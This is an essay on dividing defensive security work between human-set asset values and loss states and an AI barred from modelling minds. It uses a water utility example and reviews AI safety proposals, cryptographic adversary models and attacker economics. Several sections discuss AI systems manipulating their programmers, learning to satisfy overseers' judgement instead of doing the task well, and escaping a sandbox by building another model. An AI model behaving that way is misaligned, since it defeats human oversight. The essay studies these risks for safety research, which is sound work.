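# Dividing security work between human-set asset values and an AI that does not model minds

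## The design and the proposals behind it

Defensive security is the work of finding the ways someone could damage, steal or misuse something that matters, and closing them off before anyone uses them. Security teams usually do this by considering who the attackers are, what they want and what they have done recently. In one alternative, people state what is valuable and what counts as a loss, and an AI searches software and physical systems for every way the loss could happen. The AI may have detailed information about pumps, locks and network protocols, but its builders keep it from representing the beliefs, goals or reasoning of people or any other agents. Such a system can be called a mind-blind AI.

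The design's ban on modelling minds comes from a few older AI safety proposals, none of them about security, and the rest comes from ordinary security practice. Nobody seems to have built the complete design, and no published text appears to describe all of it.

### A water utility

Suppose a town's water utility wants to try this design. The managers first list their assets, meaning things whose damage, theft or misuse they want to prevent, and give each an asset value, a number for how bad its loss would be. They might assign 100 to safe drinking water, 60 to pressure at the fire hydrants and 10 to the billing records. Then they define loss states, which are unacceptable conditions phrased so that a machine can check for them. One might be chlorine in the outgoing water staying above a set limit for ten minutes, and another might be billing records leaving the utility's network. They give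 the AI the plant drawings, the control software and a map of the network.

Among other things, the AI reports an attack path, which is a sequence that leads from an attacker's starting position to a loss state. It found this path without using psychology. A flaw in the remote-maintenance program lets an outsider reach the controller that sets the chlorine dose. The controller accepts any dose it receives, and the alarm that should catch the error takes its readings from the same controller.

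The work falls into four stages:

1. **Stating values.** People produce the assets, the asset values and the loss states.
2. **Searching.** The AI takes the loss states, the drawings and the code, and returns attack paths, each with its feasibility: the time, equipment, access and computation it requires.
3. **Ranking.** The paths need an order, because there will be more of them than the utility can fix this year. Asset values and feasibility both feed into it.
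4. **Allocating protection.** The utility spends its budget on fixes, guards and spare parts, and the altered plant goes back to the AI for another search.

The search needs only the loss states. The asset values can go directly to the ranking, so the AI does not have to learn why people object to too much chlorine.

### The risk formula, and a term without an owner

Security has standard terms for most of this. The US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon, DHS (2010), defines an asset as a person, structure, facility, information, material or process that has value, and a vulnerability as a feature that leaves an asset open to exploitation or a hazard. The attack surface is the set of points where someone outside a system's trusted part can affect it. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also includes points where an attacker could extract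 data. A threat is anything with the potential to do harm. For deliberate attacks, the DHS lexicon notes that analysts generally estimate threat as the likelihood that an adversary attempts the attack, which includes both the adversary's intent and its capability.

The usual way of combining these, which FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, describes as widely used, is

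risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

With the measures that DHS gives for threat and vulnerability, the formula for a single attack path *i* becomes

R(i) = P(attempt i) × P(success i | attempt i) × L(i),

where L(i) is the loss if the attack succeeds. Not everyone reads the multiplication signs so literally, and the formula has critics. The committee behind the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) thought threat, vulnerability and consequence a philosophically suitable way to break risk into parts, while Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that methods built on the product can misdirect spending on protection against terrorists. As a definition of terms, though, it shows where the design has a gap.

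People handle consequence by setting the asset values, and the AI handles vulnerability by finding the attack paths, but nobody is responsible for threat. In conventional practice, government agencies are. FEMA's *Lesson 5 Print Version*, a lesson on protecting buildings, leaves reducing threat to intelligence and law enforcement, who try to arrest terrorists before they attack. The utility's managers have no such staff, and the AI is not allowed to consider threat at all.

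Leaving out the threat term can reverse the ranking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attempt on the chlorine controller would succeed with probability 0.2 and an attempt on the billing records with probability 0.8. Vulnerability times consequence is 0.2 × 100 = 20 for the chlorine and 0.8 × 10 = 8 for the records, so the chlorine comes first. But suppose the chance that someone tries the attack in a given year is 1% for the chlorine and 50% for the records. Multiplying by these chances gives 0.2 and 4, so the records come first by a factor of twenty. Omitting the term gives the same order as assuming that every attack is equally likely to be tried. Whether that assumption amounts to a hidden model of the attacker is a question for the ranking stage.

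The nearest precedent for the design fills this gap by modelling the attacker. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) contrasts two ways of analysing an industrial site or a monument. A threat-driven analysis starts from scenarios that intelligence supports, so it may miss attacks that an inventive adversary thinks up. The paper's own asset-driven analysis starts from the site. The analyst draws up a grid with the key elements along one side (storage tank, pipeline, people, computer network) and types of attack along the other (explosive, chemical, cyber, sabotage), and marks every cell where the attack could hurt the element. Each marked cell is a scenario, and the analyst works out the losses and the attacker's chance of success without considering whether anyone would try it. This is very close to stages one and two, with human experts in place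 of the AI. McGill and colleagues then add a likelihood for each scenario, based on how attractive it would look to the adversary, because they expect adversaries to shift towards softer targets as defenders spend money. The mind-blind design tries to do without this last step.

### Why anyone would bar an AI from modelling minds

The people who proposed the ban were worried about larger dangers than a poisoned reservoir. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, called his version a behaviorist genie. A genie in this sense is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks its user sets. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, describes an AI that avoids modelling minds in more detail than some whitelisted class of models. The whitelist could include a crude model of a person, provided it was clearly too simple to be sapient.

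The restriction is partly meant to avoid what the entry calls mindcrime, the possibility that a simulation detailed enough to predict a person is also detailed enough to be wronged. It should also make it harder for the AI to manipulate its programmers or improve itself, and stop it from modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations. That last concern probably doesn't matter for a water utility, but the claim that an AI could be extremely good with material objects and technology, poor with minds, and still do something important does apply. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* mentions inventing nanotechnology as something such a system might do.

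Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) give the fullest argument in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Their central example is an AI that designs a city's mass transit system and produces sensible-looking plans when tested on made-up cities. They think whether its designers should trust it depends on whether it models humans. If it does, it may have learned what humans approve of, which overlaps with good transit design but isn't the same thing, and the people checking the plans are using the same judgement that the system has learned to satisfy. If it models only trains and passenger flows, their approval is better evidence that a plan is good. They compare the system that models humans to a student who has studied past exams instead of the subject. Modelling humans removes what they call an independent audit. They concede that avoiding human models doesn't fully restore it, because designers who keep debugging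 a system until its output looks right are themselves selecting for output that looks right.

This seems to be their best argument for security purposes, but it applies more to some of the AI's reports than to others. When the AI reports an attack path, the utility can test it on a copy of the controller, and a false path will fail however persuasive the report is. When the AI reports that no paths remain, the utility has no such test. People have to judge whether the search was thorough, and an AI that knew what reassures engineers would be a liability there.

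Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a design mistake can do more damage in a system that knows a lot about human preferences than in one that doesn't. Their toy example is an objective with its sign reversed. They include manipulation in this concern because they think a system that models people accurately is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them. They repeat the concern about mind crime, and add that a model of a human may itself behave like an agent inside the larger system, though they think the extra risk from this is small. A sign error would also be dangerous in a mind-blind AI. If the sign were flipped on a machine-readable list of loss states, the AI would pursue those states as competently as it would otherwise prevent them, since the ban limits what it knows about people but not what it knows about chlorine, for example.

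Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that its reasoning stays within that sandbox. Hubinger hoped it would be easier to stop the AI from forming dangerous goals if it did not model humans, but did not think the sandbox was enough, because a model whose reasoning stays inside it could still build another model whose reasoning does not.

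### The objections

The proposers were the first to raise most of the objections. Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that it isn't obvious how to make good use of a system with no human model. Somebody has to turn a useful task into a well-specified problem that doesn't mention people, and explicit specifications tend to leave out things that people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant also doubted that tasks can be free of human traces. A transit system is for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it. Arbital makes this difficulty look worse. One of its requirements is a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human, including when it models something that humans have partly affected, such as control software written by contractors.

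Another concern is competitiveness, or whether anyone would accept the loss of performance. A sceptical commenter on the Arbital entry calls it shocking to suppose that people would take such a massive hit for safety. The commenter also doubts the benefit, arguing that an AI that is under control until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble anyway. Hubinger's concern was that STEM AI cannot help align other AI systems, since that work involves thinking about humans, so it might speed up technology in general without making the next AI any safer.

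Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put the performance objection in terms of information in a comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's post. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of ways an AI might behave, so *n* bits pick out one behaviour from 2ⁿ. He argued that the most useful systems will be the ones that take in and correctly interpret the most information. But a system that has so much information about what people want understands people, even if nobody intended it to, and withholding that information would also take away its usefulness. Shah thought the approach was technically feasible but strategically hopeless, except perhaps where strong global coordination or a single developer's large lead made it possible to give up performance.

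Shah and Garrabrant discussed the subject again in February 2021, and *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited transcript. Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed by then. He argued that an overseer has some chance of telling thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans, but much less chance of telling honest thoughts about humans from manipulative ones, so the restriction should cover all human modelling. Shah partly agreed, accepting that feedback on an AI's reasoning carries far more information about humans than feedback on its results, at least when the task is something like physics. He still preferred the route with human oversight, and guessed it was more than 100 times as likely to work as an overall plan. They largely agreed that anyone who takes Garrabrant's route should exclude reasoning about all agents, not only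 humans. This is awkward for a security tool, because reasoning about an abstract "rational attacker" is reasoning about an agent.

### Why security is a fair place to try it

Much of that argument was about whether AI systems that do not model minds could get the world safely through the arrival of superhuman AI. A water utility has the much smaller goal of reducing the number of ways to poison the water, so even a partial solution is worth having.

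The task also suits the restriction better than most. Kumar and Garrabrant said somebody would have to translate human concerns into problems that a machine can work on without understanding those concerns, and writing loss states does this. The AI gets Shah's bits from the short list of loss states instead of from a model of the people who wrote it. It can also learn from results alone, without anyone coaching it on how to reason, because a simulated plant either reaches the loss state or doesn't.

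There is reason to expect that a machine could do the search itself. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, predicted that AI tools would soon be good enough to find flaws from a copy of a shipped product, without its source code. But the leading tools of this kind run on language models trained on vast amounts of human writing, so their success is weak evidence of how an AI without that training would do. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves gave hacking into supposedly secure systems as an example of a task that a good psychological model makes easier, because it helps predict people's mistakes. Attackers are free to use an AI with such a model.

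## Describing attackers by ability or by motive

Before the water utility can search for attack paths, someone has to tell the AI what an attacker can do at the start. The attacker might be able to send traffic to the plant over the internet, or have a staff login or a key to the pump house. A capability-only adversary model lists abilities like these and leaves out what the attacker wants. A motive model adds goals, costs, beliefs or habits to predict which of the possible attacks someone will choose.

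An AI that does not model minds can use only models that describe attackers by their abilities. Cryptographers have relied on such models for more than forty years, which is good evidence that people can do serious defensive work without a theory of what attackers are like. Several researchers who study online crime think, based on data, that this approach wastes much of a defender's effort.

### An attacker who controls the network

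Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, studied protocols, which are fixed sequences of messages that one user follows to send another a secret. In public-key encryption, each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that user, and a private key, which only that user holds and which decrypts them. E(B, M) means the message M encrypted with B's public key.

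They assumed that the encryption is unbreakable and that nobody can tamper with the directory of public keys. They gave the attacker, whom they called a saboteur, almost every other ability. The saboteur, Z, can obtain any message on the network. Z is also a legitimate user, so Z can start a conversation with anyone and anyone can contact Z. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) stated explicitly that the saboteur can also alter messages and impersonate other users.

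A few rules fix what Z can work out. In modern form, close to the one in UT Austin's lecture slides, they are:

- From a message with several parts, Z can take out each part.
- From several parts, Z can assemble a message.
- From M and B's public key, Z can make E(B, M).
- From E(B, M), Z can recover M only with B's private key.

The protocol is insecure if Z can obtain the secret through some sequence of these moves and the replies that honest users give when they follow the protocol.

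Here is a short protocol that fails. A sends B the message (A, E(B, M), B), which consists of the sender's name, the encrypted text and the receiver's name. B decrypts the text, encrypts it again for the sender and confirms receipt with (B, E(A, M), A). Z attacks as follows:

1. Z intercepts A's message before it reaches B.
2. Z sends B the same encrypted text under Z's own name: (Z, E(B, M), B).
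3. B follows the protocol and answers the apparent sender with (B, E(Z, M), Z).
4. Z decrypts this with Z's own private key and reads M.

The repair is to put the sender's name inside the encryption, so that A sends E(B, M+A), where M+A is the secret with A's name attached. B can then see that Z didn't write the text. Dolev and Yao proved that this version is secure whatever the saboteur does.

Adding another layer of encryption breaks the protocol again. A now sends E(B, E(B, M)+A), and B replies E(A, E(A, M)+B). Z captures B's reply and treats its inner part, E(A, M)+B, as an ordinary secret, X, so the captured reply is E(A, X). Z attaches Z's name to it, encrypts the result for A and sends it to A as the start of a new conversation. A follows the protocol, strips both layers and returns X in a form that Z can read. X contains E(A, M), so Z repeats the process with that and gets M. Dolev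 and Yao found this surprising, and I doubt that many engineers would spot it by asking what a clever spy would try.

Encrypting and decrypting with the same user's keys cancel each other out, so Dolev and Yao could search for such attacks by algebra alone, without modeling a spy. They asked whether any sequence of available operations reduces a message on the network to the bare M. They proved that a protocol using only layers of encryption and decryption is secure if and only if it meets two conditions. Its messages must always carry a layer of one of the two users' encryption, and no user, in forming a reply, may ever apply their own decryption without also applying their own encryption. The short protocol above fails the second condition because B removes B's layer and adds only the sender's.

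Meadows (1995) described the result as a word problem, in which the intruder uses the system as a machine for generating words. This removes a difficulty from the previous section, where Garrabrant and Shah largely agreed that a ban on human models should cover reasoning about all agents. Z has no beliefs or plans, although it looks like an agent. It stands for everything the rules can produce, so a tool that checks whether they can produce M only has to do algebra.

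Dolev and Yao's rules treat encryption as all or nothing, with no probabilities and no partial leaks, but real encryption can leak partial information. Prost's lecture slides, *Introduction à la sécurité informatique* (2023), give the example of encrypting two messages by adding the same key to each. In binary addition, adding the two encrypted texts cancels the key and leaves the sum of the messages, from which a patient reader can often recover both. Dolev and Yao's saboteur cannot use this attack under their rules.

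### Every efficient algorithm

Modern cryptography deals with this by letting the attacker run any computation that is practical. The standard definition of secure encryption, which goes back to Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), takes the form of a game:

1. A challenger generates a pair of keys of length *n* and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
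3. The challenger flips a coin to pick *b* = 0 or 1, and returns the encryption of m_b.
4. The attacker guesses *b*.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

Adv(A, n) = | P(A guesses b) − 1/2 |.

The encryption is secure if, for every randomized polynomial-time algorithm A, this advantage is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant *c*. Polynomial time, the usual mathematical stand-in for "practical", means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

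The definition needs no theory of motives because it applies "for every algorithm A". A thief after card numbers and a student showing off may want different things, but each has to follow some procedure, and the definition covers any efficient one. The attacker also chooses the two messages, so nobody has to guess which secrets are worth reading. The usual proof shows that any algorithm that wins the game could be used to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard, and the proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm works. If the guarantee fails, either people were wrong about the mathematics or the real system differs from the one in the game.

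A guarantee that describes attackers by their abilities is stronger when it allows them more abilities, because a proof that covers a set of attackers also covers every subset of it. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, used this property to study a system whose AI agents can run commands on their host computer. They described an attacker by four numbers between 0 and 1, for network reach, power to inject messages, influence over plug-ins and access to the local machine. Any flaw that one attacker can exploit can also be exploited by another who scores at least as high on all four.

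Unlike abilities, motives can't be ranked from weaker to stronger, so a defence against attackers with one motive may not stop those with another. Making attacks unprofitable, for example, may not stop someone who wants publicity.

Assuming a more able attacker also makes security harder to achieve. With unlimited computation, an attacker could try every private key, so no public-key encryption would be secure. At the water plant, an attacker who can be anywhere with any tool can pour chlorine into the tank by hand. The search would be correct to include this attack path, but the utility would learn nothing from it, so someone has to limit the abilities the attacker is assumed to have.

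### Scoring the effort

One way to set a limit is to grade attackers by effort. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products, calls the effort an attack requires its attack potential. Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, lists the five factors that evaluators score: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity (how much access the attacker gets) and equipment. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses a very similar list in its certification guidance. GlobalPlatform (2026) gives the general point ranges for four of the factors:

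| Factor | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (multiple experts) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |

An attack at the lower end of every row scores 1 and an attack at the upper end scores 48, before any points for equipment. For smart cards, evaluators score devising an attack separately from carrying it out, because an attack that takes experts months to discover may be easy to repeat.

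The score is close to what this design calls feasibility, and an AI could estimate it from facts about the product. Evaluators use it to decide how thoroughly to test. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), for example, lets evaluators of a product built from already certified components test it only against attackers with "basic attack potential". They can also skip flaws that were public before the components' evaluation, unless something such as a new technology has significantly reduced the effort needed to exploit them. An AI that supplies expertise on demand is presumably such a technology.

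Early editions of the standard defined attack potential by an attacker's expertise, resources and motivation. The accompanying guidance covered what motivation might indicate, including how likely an attack was and how much effort an attacker would make, but the points table had no row for motivation. Evaluators were supposed to account for an attacker's determination by scoring the expertise and resources a determined attacker would acquire.

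### Attackers who want something

Other fields include motivation when they define threat, as the DHS definition does. In 1958, the political scientist J. David Singer expressed perceived threat as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent, so a heavily armed ally judged to have no hostile intent is not perceived as a threat.

Some cryptographers have put motives into their models. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, considered people who each hold a share of a secret and can recover it only by pooling the shares. Suppose there are three people, all three shares are necessary, and each person wants to learn the secret but would prefer that the others didn't. Sending your share doesn't affect what you learn, but it can let the others learn the secret. Withholding is therefore never worse and sometimes better, and if everyone withholds,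 nobody learns the secret. Halpern and Teague showed that no protocol with a fixed limit on its length solves this problem. A protocol of random length can, because nobody knows which round will reveal the secret, and the others stop as soon as they catch someone cheating.

The motive model is stricter here than traditional cryptography, which divides people into honest users, who follow the protocol, and attackers, who may do anything. Halpern and Teague asked whether the honest users would want to follow it. A utility that searches only for outside attackers assumes, as traditional cryptography does of honest users, that its own staff will follow the rules.

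*Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) applied the idea to outside attackers. A designer chooses a protocol, and an attacker who knows it then chooses an attack. The attacker gains a payoff for breaking properties such as privacy and loses some of it for each participant it corrupts. The designer tries to choose a protocol that is not worth attacking. Assuming that the payoffs are known makes it possible to get round some results that show full security to be impossible, but the assurance holds only as long as those payoffs are right.

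### Attacks that never come

The empirical case for motive models begins with the observation that most internet users are unharmed. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) starts from the textbook picture of one defender and one determined attacker, in which the defender has to block every possible attack. Herley pointed out that this picture can't describe two billion internet users. Even with two million criminals, users would outnumber them a thousand to one. If blocking every attack were necessary, blocking most of them would be worthless, and nobody could sensibly choose between two partial defences.

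Criminals who want money also need their average gain to exceed their average cost, counting failed attempts. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of someone whose bank password is their dog's name. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes $2 of work to find out a stranger's dog's name, one name in 5,000 opens an account, and an open account yields $1,000. The average gain is 20 cents per person, so the attacker loses an average of $1.80 on each. The weakness is real, but a criminal who tried to exploit it across a million people would lose about $1.8 million.

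Herley also worked out how hard it is to find the right victims. Let *d* be the fraction of people worth attacking and T the success rate that the attacker needs to make a profit. When *d* is small, the attacker needs a way of picking targets for which

(share of good targets picked) / (share of bad targets picked) ≥ T/d.

If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs to succeed in one attack out of 20, the ratio has to be at least 0.05/0.0001 = 500. Mammograms, after decades of research, reach about 14.5. An attacker can raise the ratio by being more selective, but then misses most of the good targets.

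Allodi, Massacci and Williams looked for this reluctance in records of real attacks. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, describe an attacker who already has an exploit, which is a working method of using a particular flaw, and is deciding when to pay for another. The old exploit loses value as people install patches. If it initially works on a fraction θ of N machines and patches spread at rate λ, then after time *t* it works on N·θ·e^(−λt) of them. The attacker does best to introduce a new exploit at time

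T* = (1/δ) · ln[ C/r − (δ/(λ+δ)) · Δθ · N ],

provided the bracket is at least 1. C is the cost of the new exploit, *r* the revenue per machine, δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and Δθ the extra fraction of machines that the new exploit reaches. A costlier exploit means a longer wait, and more new victims mean a shorter one. A second flaw in the same version of a program opens no new machines, so Δθ is zero and the attacker has little reason to bother with it.

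They tested this on data from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years each. For each pair of successive attacks on a computer, they checked whether the second used the same flaw as the first. It usually did, in every category of software. A second attack became as likely to use a new flaw as the old one only after around 800 days, and about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart relied on the same exploit. Attacks on two different flaws in the same version were generally the rarest, as the model predicts. Internet Explorer was the exception because of a single pair of flaws for which the second exploit was essentially a copy of the first, so C was close to zero. The results for server software were mixed.

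Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, had already found that one flaw accounted for the great majority of attacks on each version of a program. The later paper also cites evidence that mass attackers on the web used about 100 of the 50,000 flaws then in public databases. These figures are striking for a defender with a limited budget, but they support a claim about attackers as a whole much better than a detailed theory of their decisions. The statistical model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit, and Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of people skilled enough to write exploits could produce a similar pattern even if attackers were not averse to work.

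### Which attackers the evidence covers

The data come from 2013 and earlier and describe mass attackers, who go after anyone running software they can exploit. Allodi and colleagues exclude groups that study a single valuable target, and Herley accepts that defending against everything is appropriate in what he calls high-assurance settings. The utility faces both kinds of attacker. Its billing records sit on an ordinary office network, where the findings about mass attackers apply directly, but someone who wants to poison the water has to attack this plant in particular.

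Allodi (2017), in *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, written with Sandro Etalle, offers a toy model of such an attack on an industrial system. The attacker first breaks into the office network, which yields a fraction α of the total value V that the attacker sees in the target. Going on to the control system costs C₂, succeeds with probability *p* and takes time *t*, so the further gain is

p · (1 − α) · V · e^(−δt) − C₂.

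With the paper's values of V = 1000, *p* = 0.8, δ = 0.8 and C₂ = 200, and with α set at 0.3, going on is worth about 52 if it takes one unit of time and loses about 87 if it takes two. Most attackers would stop at the office and demand a ransom. For an attacker in no hurry (δ = 0), going on is worth 360 however long it takes. The paper's example is the attack on Ukraine's power grid, where the attackers spent many months exploring the network before they reached the controls.

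So the same plant is safe from one attacker and exposed to another, depending on the attacker's δ. The utility can't observe δ or V. Allodi notes that a human rights activist may value defacing a public service but refuse to steal customers' data, while a commercial rival may have the opposite preference. The main argument for leaving motives out is that they are hidden and they vary. Two million attack records were not enough to settle whether attackers were avoiding work or lacked the skill for it, and a town's utility will have far fewer.

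Motives and costs also change. Herley thought that making money from a hacked computer was harder than breaking into it. He considered stolen bank passwords the best of several poor options, and thought ransomware worked mainly on people without good backups. Ransomware gangs have since extorted hospitals, city governments and the operator of a major fuel pipeline. They didn't need to sell what they stole, because the victim would pay to get it back. Many ways of breaking in that had looked worthless to criminals became profitable, though the flaws themselves hadn't changed.

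Cheap AI also weakens the case for describing attackers by motive. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises a 2025 economic model by Carlini and others, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. If that cost collapses, thousands of little-used programs become worth attacking. In that case, C approaches zero in the work-averse model, and Allodi and colleagues point out that this special case is the all-powerful attacker of the older theory. A language model can also search strangers' social media for their dogs' names for very little money. The savings that motive models promise depend on attacks being expensive, and much of the expense was skilled human labour.

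The utility still cannot afford to fix every path that an all-powerful attacker might use, and cheaper attacks make this problem worse. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore ask whether it can be rational to let some attacks succeed instead of overinvesting in defence. This is probably rational for the billing records, since the utility can learn from a small theft and fix the hole. It is not reasonable for drinking water, because the utility would have to wait for a poisoning attempt to learn which route to block.

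However, Herley's complaint that an all-or-nothing view makes trade-offs impossible doesn't apply to graded models. The utility can aim to raise the effort required by the easiest path to the chlorine controller from three days to three months, and count this as progress without knowing who would attack. An AI can also use part of the work-averse result without modeling anyone's reluctance to work. Attackers preferred flaws with simple, reliable exploits, and the AI can assess simplicity from the flaw itself.

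### How motive gets into a capability model

A limit on ability can also be a guess about motive. The utility can rely on mathematics to leave out attackers who can break the encryption, but leaving out attackers who spend six months on the job relies on an opinion about what a small town's water is worth to them. People can buy time, expertise and equipment, so a cap on any of them is largely a cap on how much someone is willing to spend. The same is true of a row in the Common Criteria's table. Ruiz Gualda describes attack potential, from the developer's side, as what the product's "assumed attackers" possess, so someone has to decide what to assume about them.

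Small choices have the same effect. GlobalPlatform mentions a "not practical" rating for attacks that a person cannot carry out in a useful time, but how long is useful depends on what the attacker wants. A stolen business plan may lose its value in a month, while the layout of a water plant stays useful for decades. Jamshidi and colleagues sometimes combine their scores for four abilities into a single number, with weights set to reflect realistic business priorities. Those weights add a judgment about how important each ability is, which the separate scores do not include. Even Dolev and Yao's saboteur, who controls every cable, is a wiretapper who never phones B pretending to be from the IT department, though many real intruders would start with that call.

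The utility can avoid some of this by not fixing the limit in advance. It can run the search several times, first for an outsider with an internet connection and a week to spare, then with more time, then with a staff login, and record the weakest attacker who can reach each loss state. Since a stronger attacker keeps every path that a weaker one has, each run's results include those of the run before. The judgement about who would bother to attack then moves to the ranking stage, where people can see it and argue about it. But the managers still have to think of abilities such as the staff login, because the search leaves out any they don't list.

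Deciding which outcomes count as a break also involves assumptions about motive. As Meadows objected, the Dolev–Yao model detects only failures of secrecy. A saboteur who controls the network could discard every message, and the protocol would still count as secure because M never leaked. The game for encryption requires the two messages to have equal length, so an attacker who learns something from a message's length has not broken the scheme. Both definitions suit a defender whose enemies want to read messages. The utility's list of loss states has a similar gap. It includes too much chlorine but not too little, so the AI would not count it as harm if an attacker shut off the chlorine and sent out untreated water.

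## Stating what is valuable and what counts as a loss

The managers can add "too little chlorine" to their loss states in a minute, but knowing whether the list is then complete is harder. The AI can't tell them, because it takes the list as given.

The humans have to supply the assets, their values, the loss states and a rule for combining losses that happen together. In principle, none of this requires an attacker. *System Security* (Winstead, Chan and Willett) describes security as freedom from conditions that may lead to the loss of assets with undesired consequences. Such conditions include burst pipes as well as sabotage.

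### From "keep the water safe" to a condition a machine can check

Suppose the managers begin with "keep the water safe". No simulator can test this, so they have to choose a substance, a place to measure it, a limit and a duration. US drinking-water rules supply some of the numbers. The limit for chlorine is 4 milligrams per litre, but it applies to a yearly average, so it says little about an attack that lasts an afternoon. The rule for too little chlorine is closer to what they need. At plants that draw on rivers or lakes, disinfectant in the water entering the pipes may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. If c(t) is the concentration in the water leaving the plant at time *t*, the managers might write:

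- Too much: c(t) > 4 for ten minutes without a break.
- Too little: c(t) < 0.2 for four hours without a break.

The first condition has a hole. Someone could dose the water at fifty times the limit for nine minutes, pause for one, and start again, and the plant would never reach the loss state. It would be better to add up the excess over a whole day and compare it with a limit D, the largest excess that the utility's health advisers consider harmless:

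∫ max(0, c(t) − 4) dt > D.

The managers also have to define c(t) as the chlorine level in the simulated water, not the figure on the operators' screen. In the attack path from the first section, the alarm took its readings from the controller that the attacker had reached. If the loss state used the same readings, an attacker who falsified them could poison the town without the simulation recording a loss.

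Even the improved version leaves out most of what people mean by safe water. It covers one chemical at one point, but someone could pump a different poison into the pipes from a house downstream. It applies the same standard to everyone, but chlorine at ordinary tap-water levels can harm dialysis patients if it gets into their treatment. It also leaves out trust, and a convincing fake warning could stop a whole town from drinking safe water. The managers can add more loss states, but only for cases they think of, so Kumar and Garrabrant's old worry about explicit specifications fully applies here.

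Theft needs its own definition because the stolen records are still there afterwards. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) start their analysis of AI systems from the assets and distinguish four ways an attacker might read one: reading all of it, reading part of it, inferring its properties from outside signs, or observing only when and how often someone uses it. The utility's original loss state, billing records leaving the network, does not distinguish the theft of one customer's address from the theft of the entire file. It also does not cover a clerk who reads a neighbour's bill on the office screen.

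### Adding losses up

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has published a worked example of weights and a combining rule. It belongs to the laboratory's Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), a method for protecting infrastructure from sabotage by computer. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, score a real accident at a power plant. The plant lost power during commissioning, two oil pumps failed to start, and a steam turbine wrecked itself, costing $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income. A team rates such an event at 0, 1, 3 or 5 on each criterion and multiplies by a weight:

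| Criterion | Weight | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Duration | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Breadth (how widely the affected technology is used) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Confidence in the system afterwards | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The total is 38 points out of a possible 70, or 54%.

Adding points lets one kind of harm substitute for another, so an event that killed several people and did nothing else would score only 2 × 5 = 10 points, or 14%. Freeman and colleagues tell organisations to adjust the weights, which typically run from 1 to 3. But even with safety at 3 and everything else at 1, the wrecked turbine scores 18 points and the deaths 15. Managers who put lives first need a different rule, such as ranking events by deaths and using the other criteria only to break ties.

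Valuing equipment piece by piece also fails when two pumps back each other up. Losing one does almost no harm but losing both empties the fire hydrants, so no value for a single pump is right. People also cannot rate every combination, since 30 pieces of equipment have 2³⁰, or more than a billion. If the managers define low pressure at the hydrants as a loss state, a simulator can work out which combinations of failures cause it. This is probably the best practical reason to start from losses instead of a list of equipment.

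### Methods that start from losses

Several established methods start by stating what is valuable and what counts as a loss. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting* (2017) criticizes traditional analysis for asking whether someone can breach security, regardless of how much the breach would harm what the system is for. The methods that try to correct this differ in how long analysts can work before they have to consider attackers.

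Of these methods, Crown Jewels Analysis, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, leaves attackers until latest. In the process described in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022), staff first name the organisation's objectives, then the tasks that each objective depends on, the system functions behind each task, and finally the devices that provide the functions. For the utility, one chain would run from safe water through disinfection and dose control to the chlorine controller. At each link, staff rate how badly losing the lower item would affect the upper one, on a four-level scale from negligible loss to total failure. A simulation then fails one or more devices and traces the damage up the chain. The output is a ranking of devices, and the "crown jewels" are those whose failure could defeat an objective. The organisation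 considers attackers only after this, when it passes the list to a separate threat assessment.

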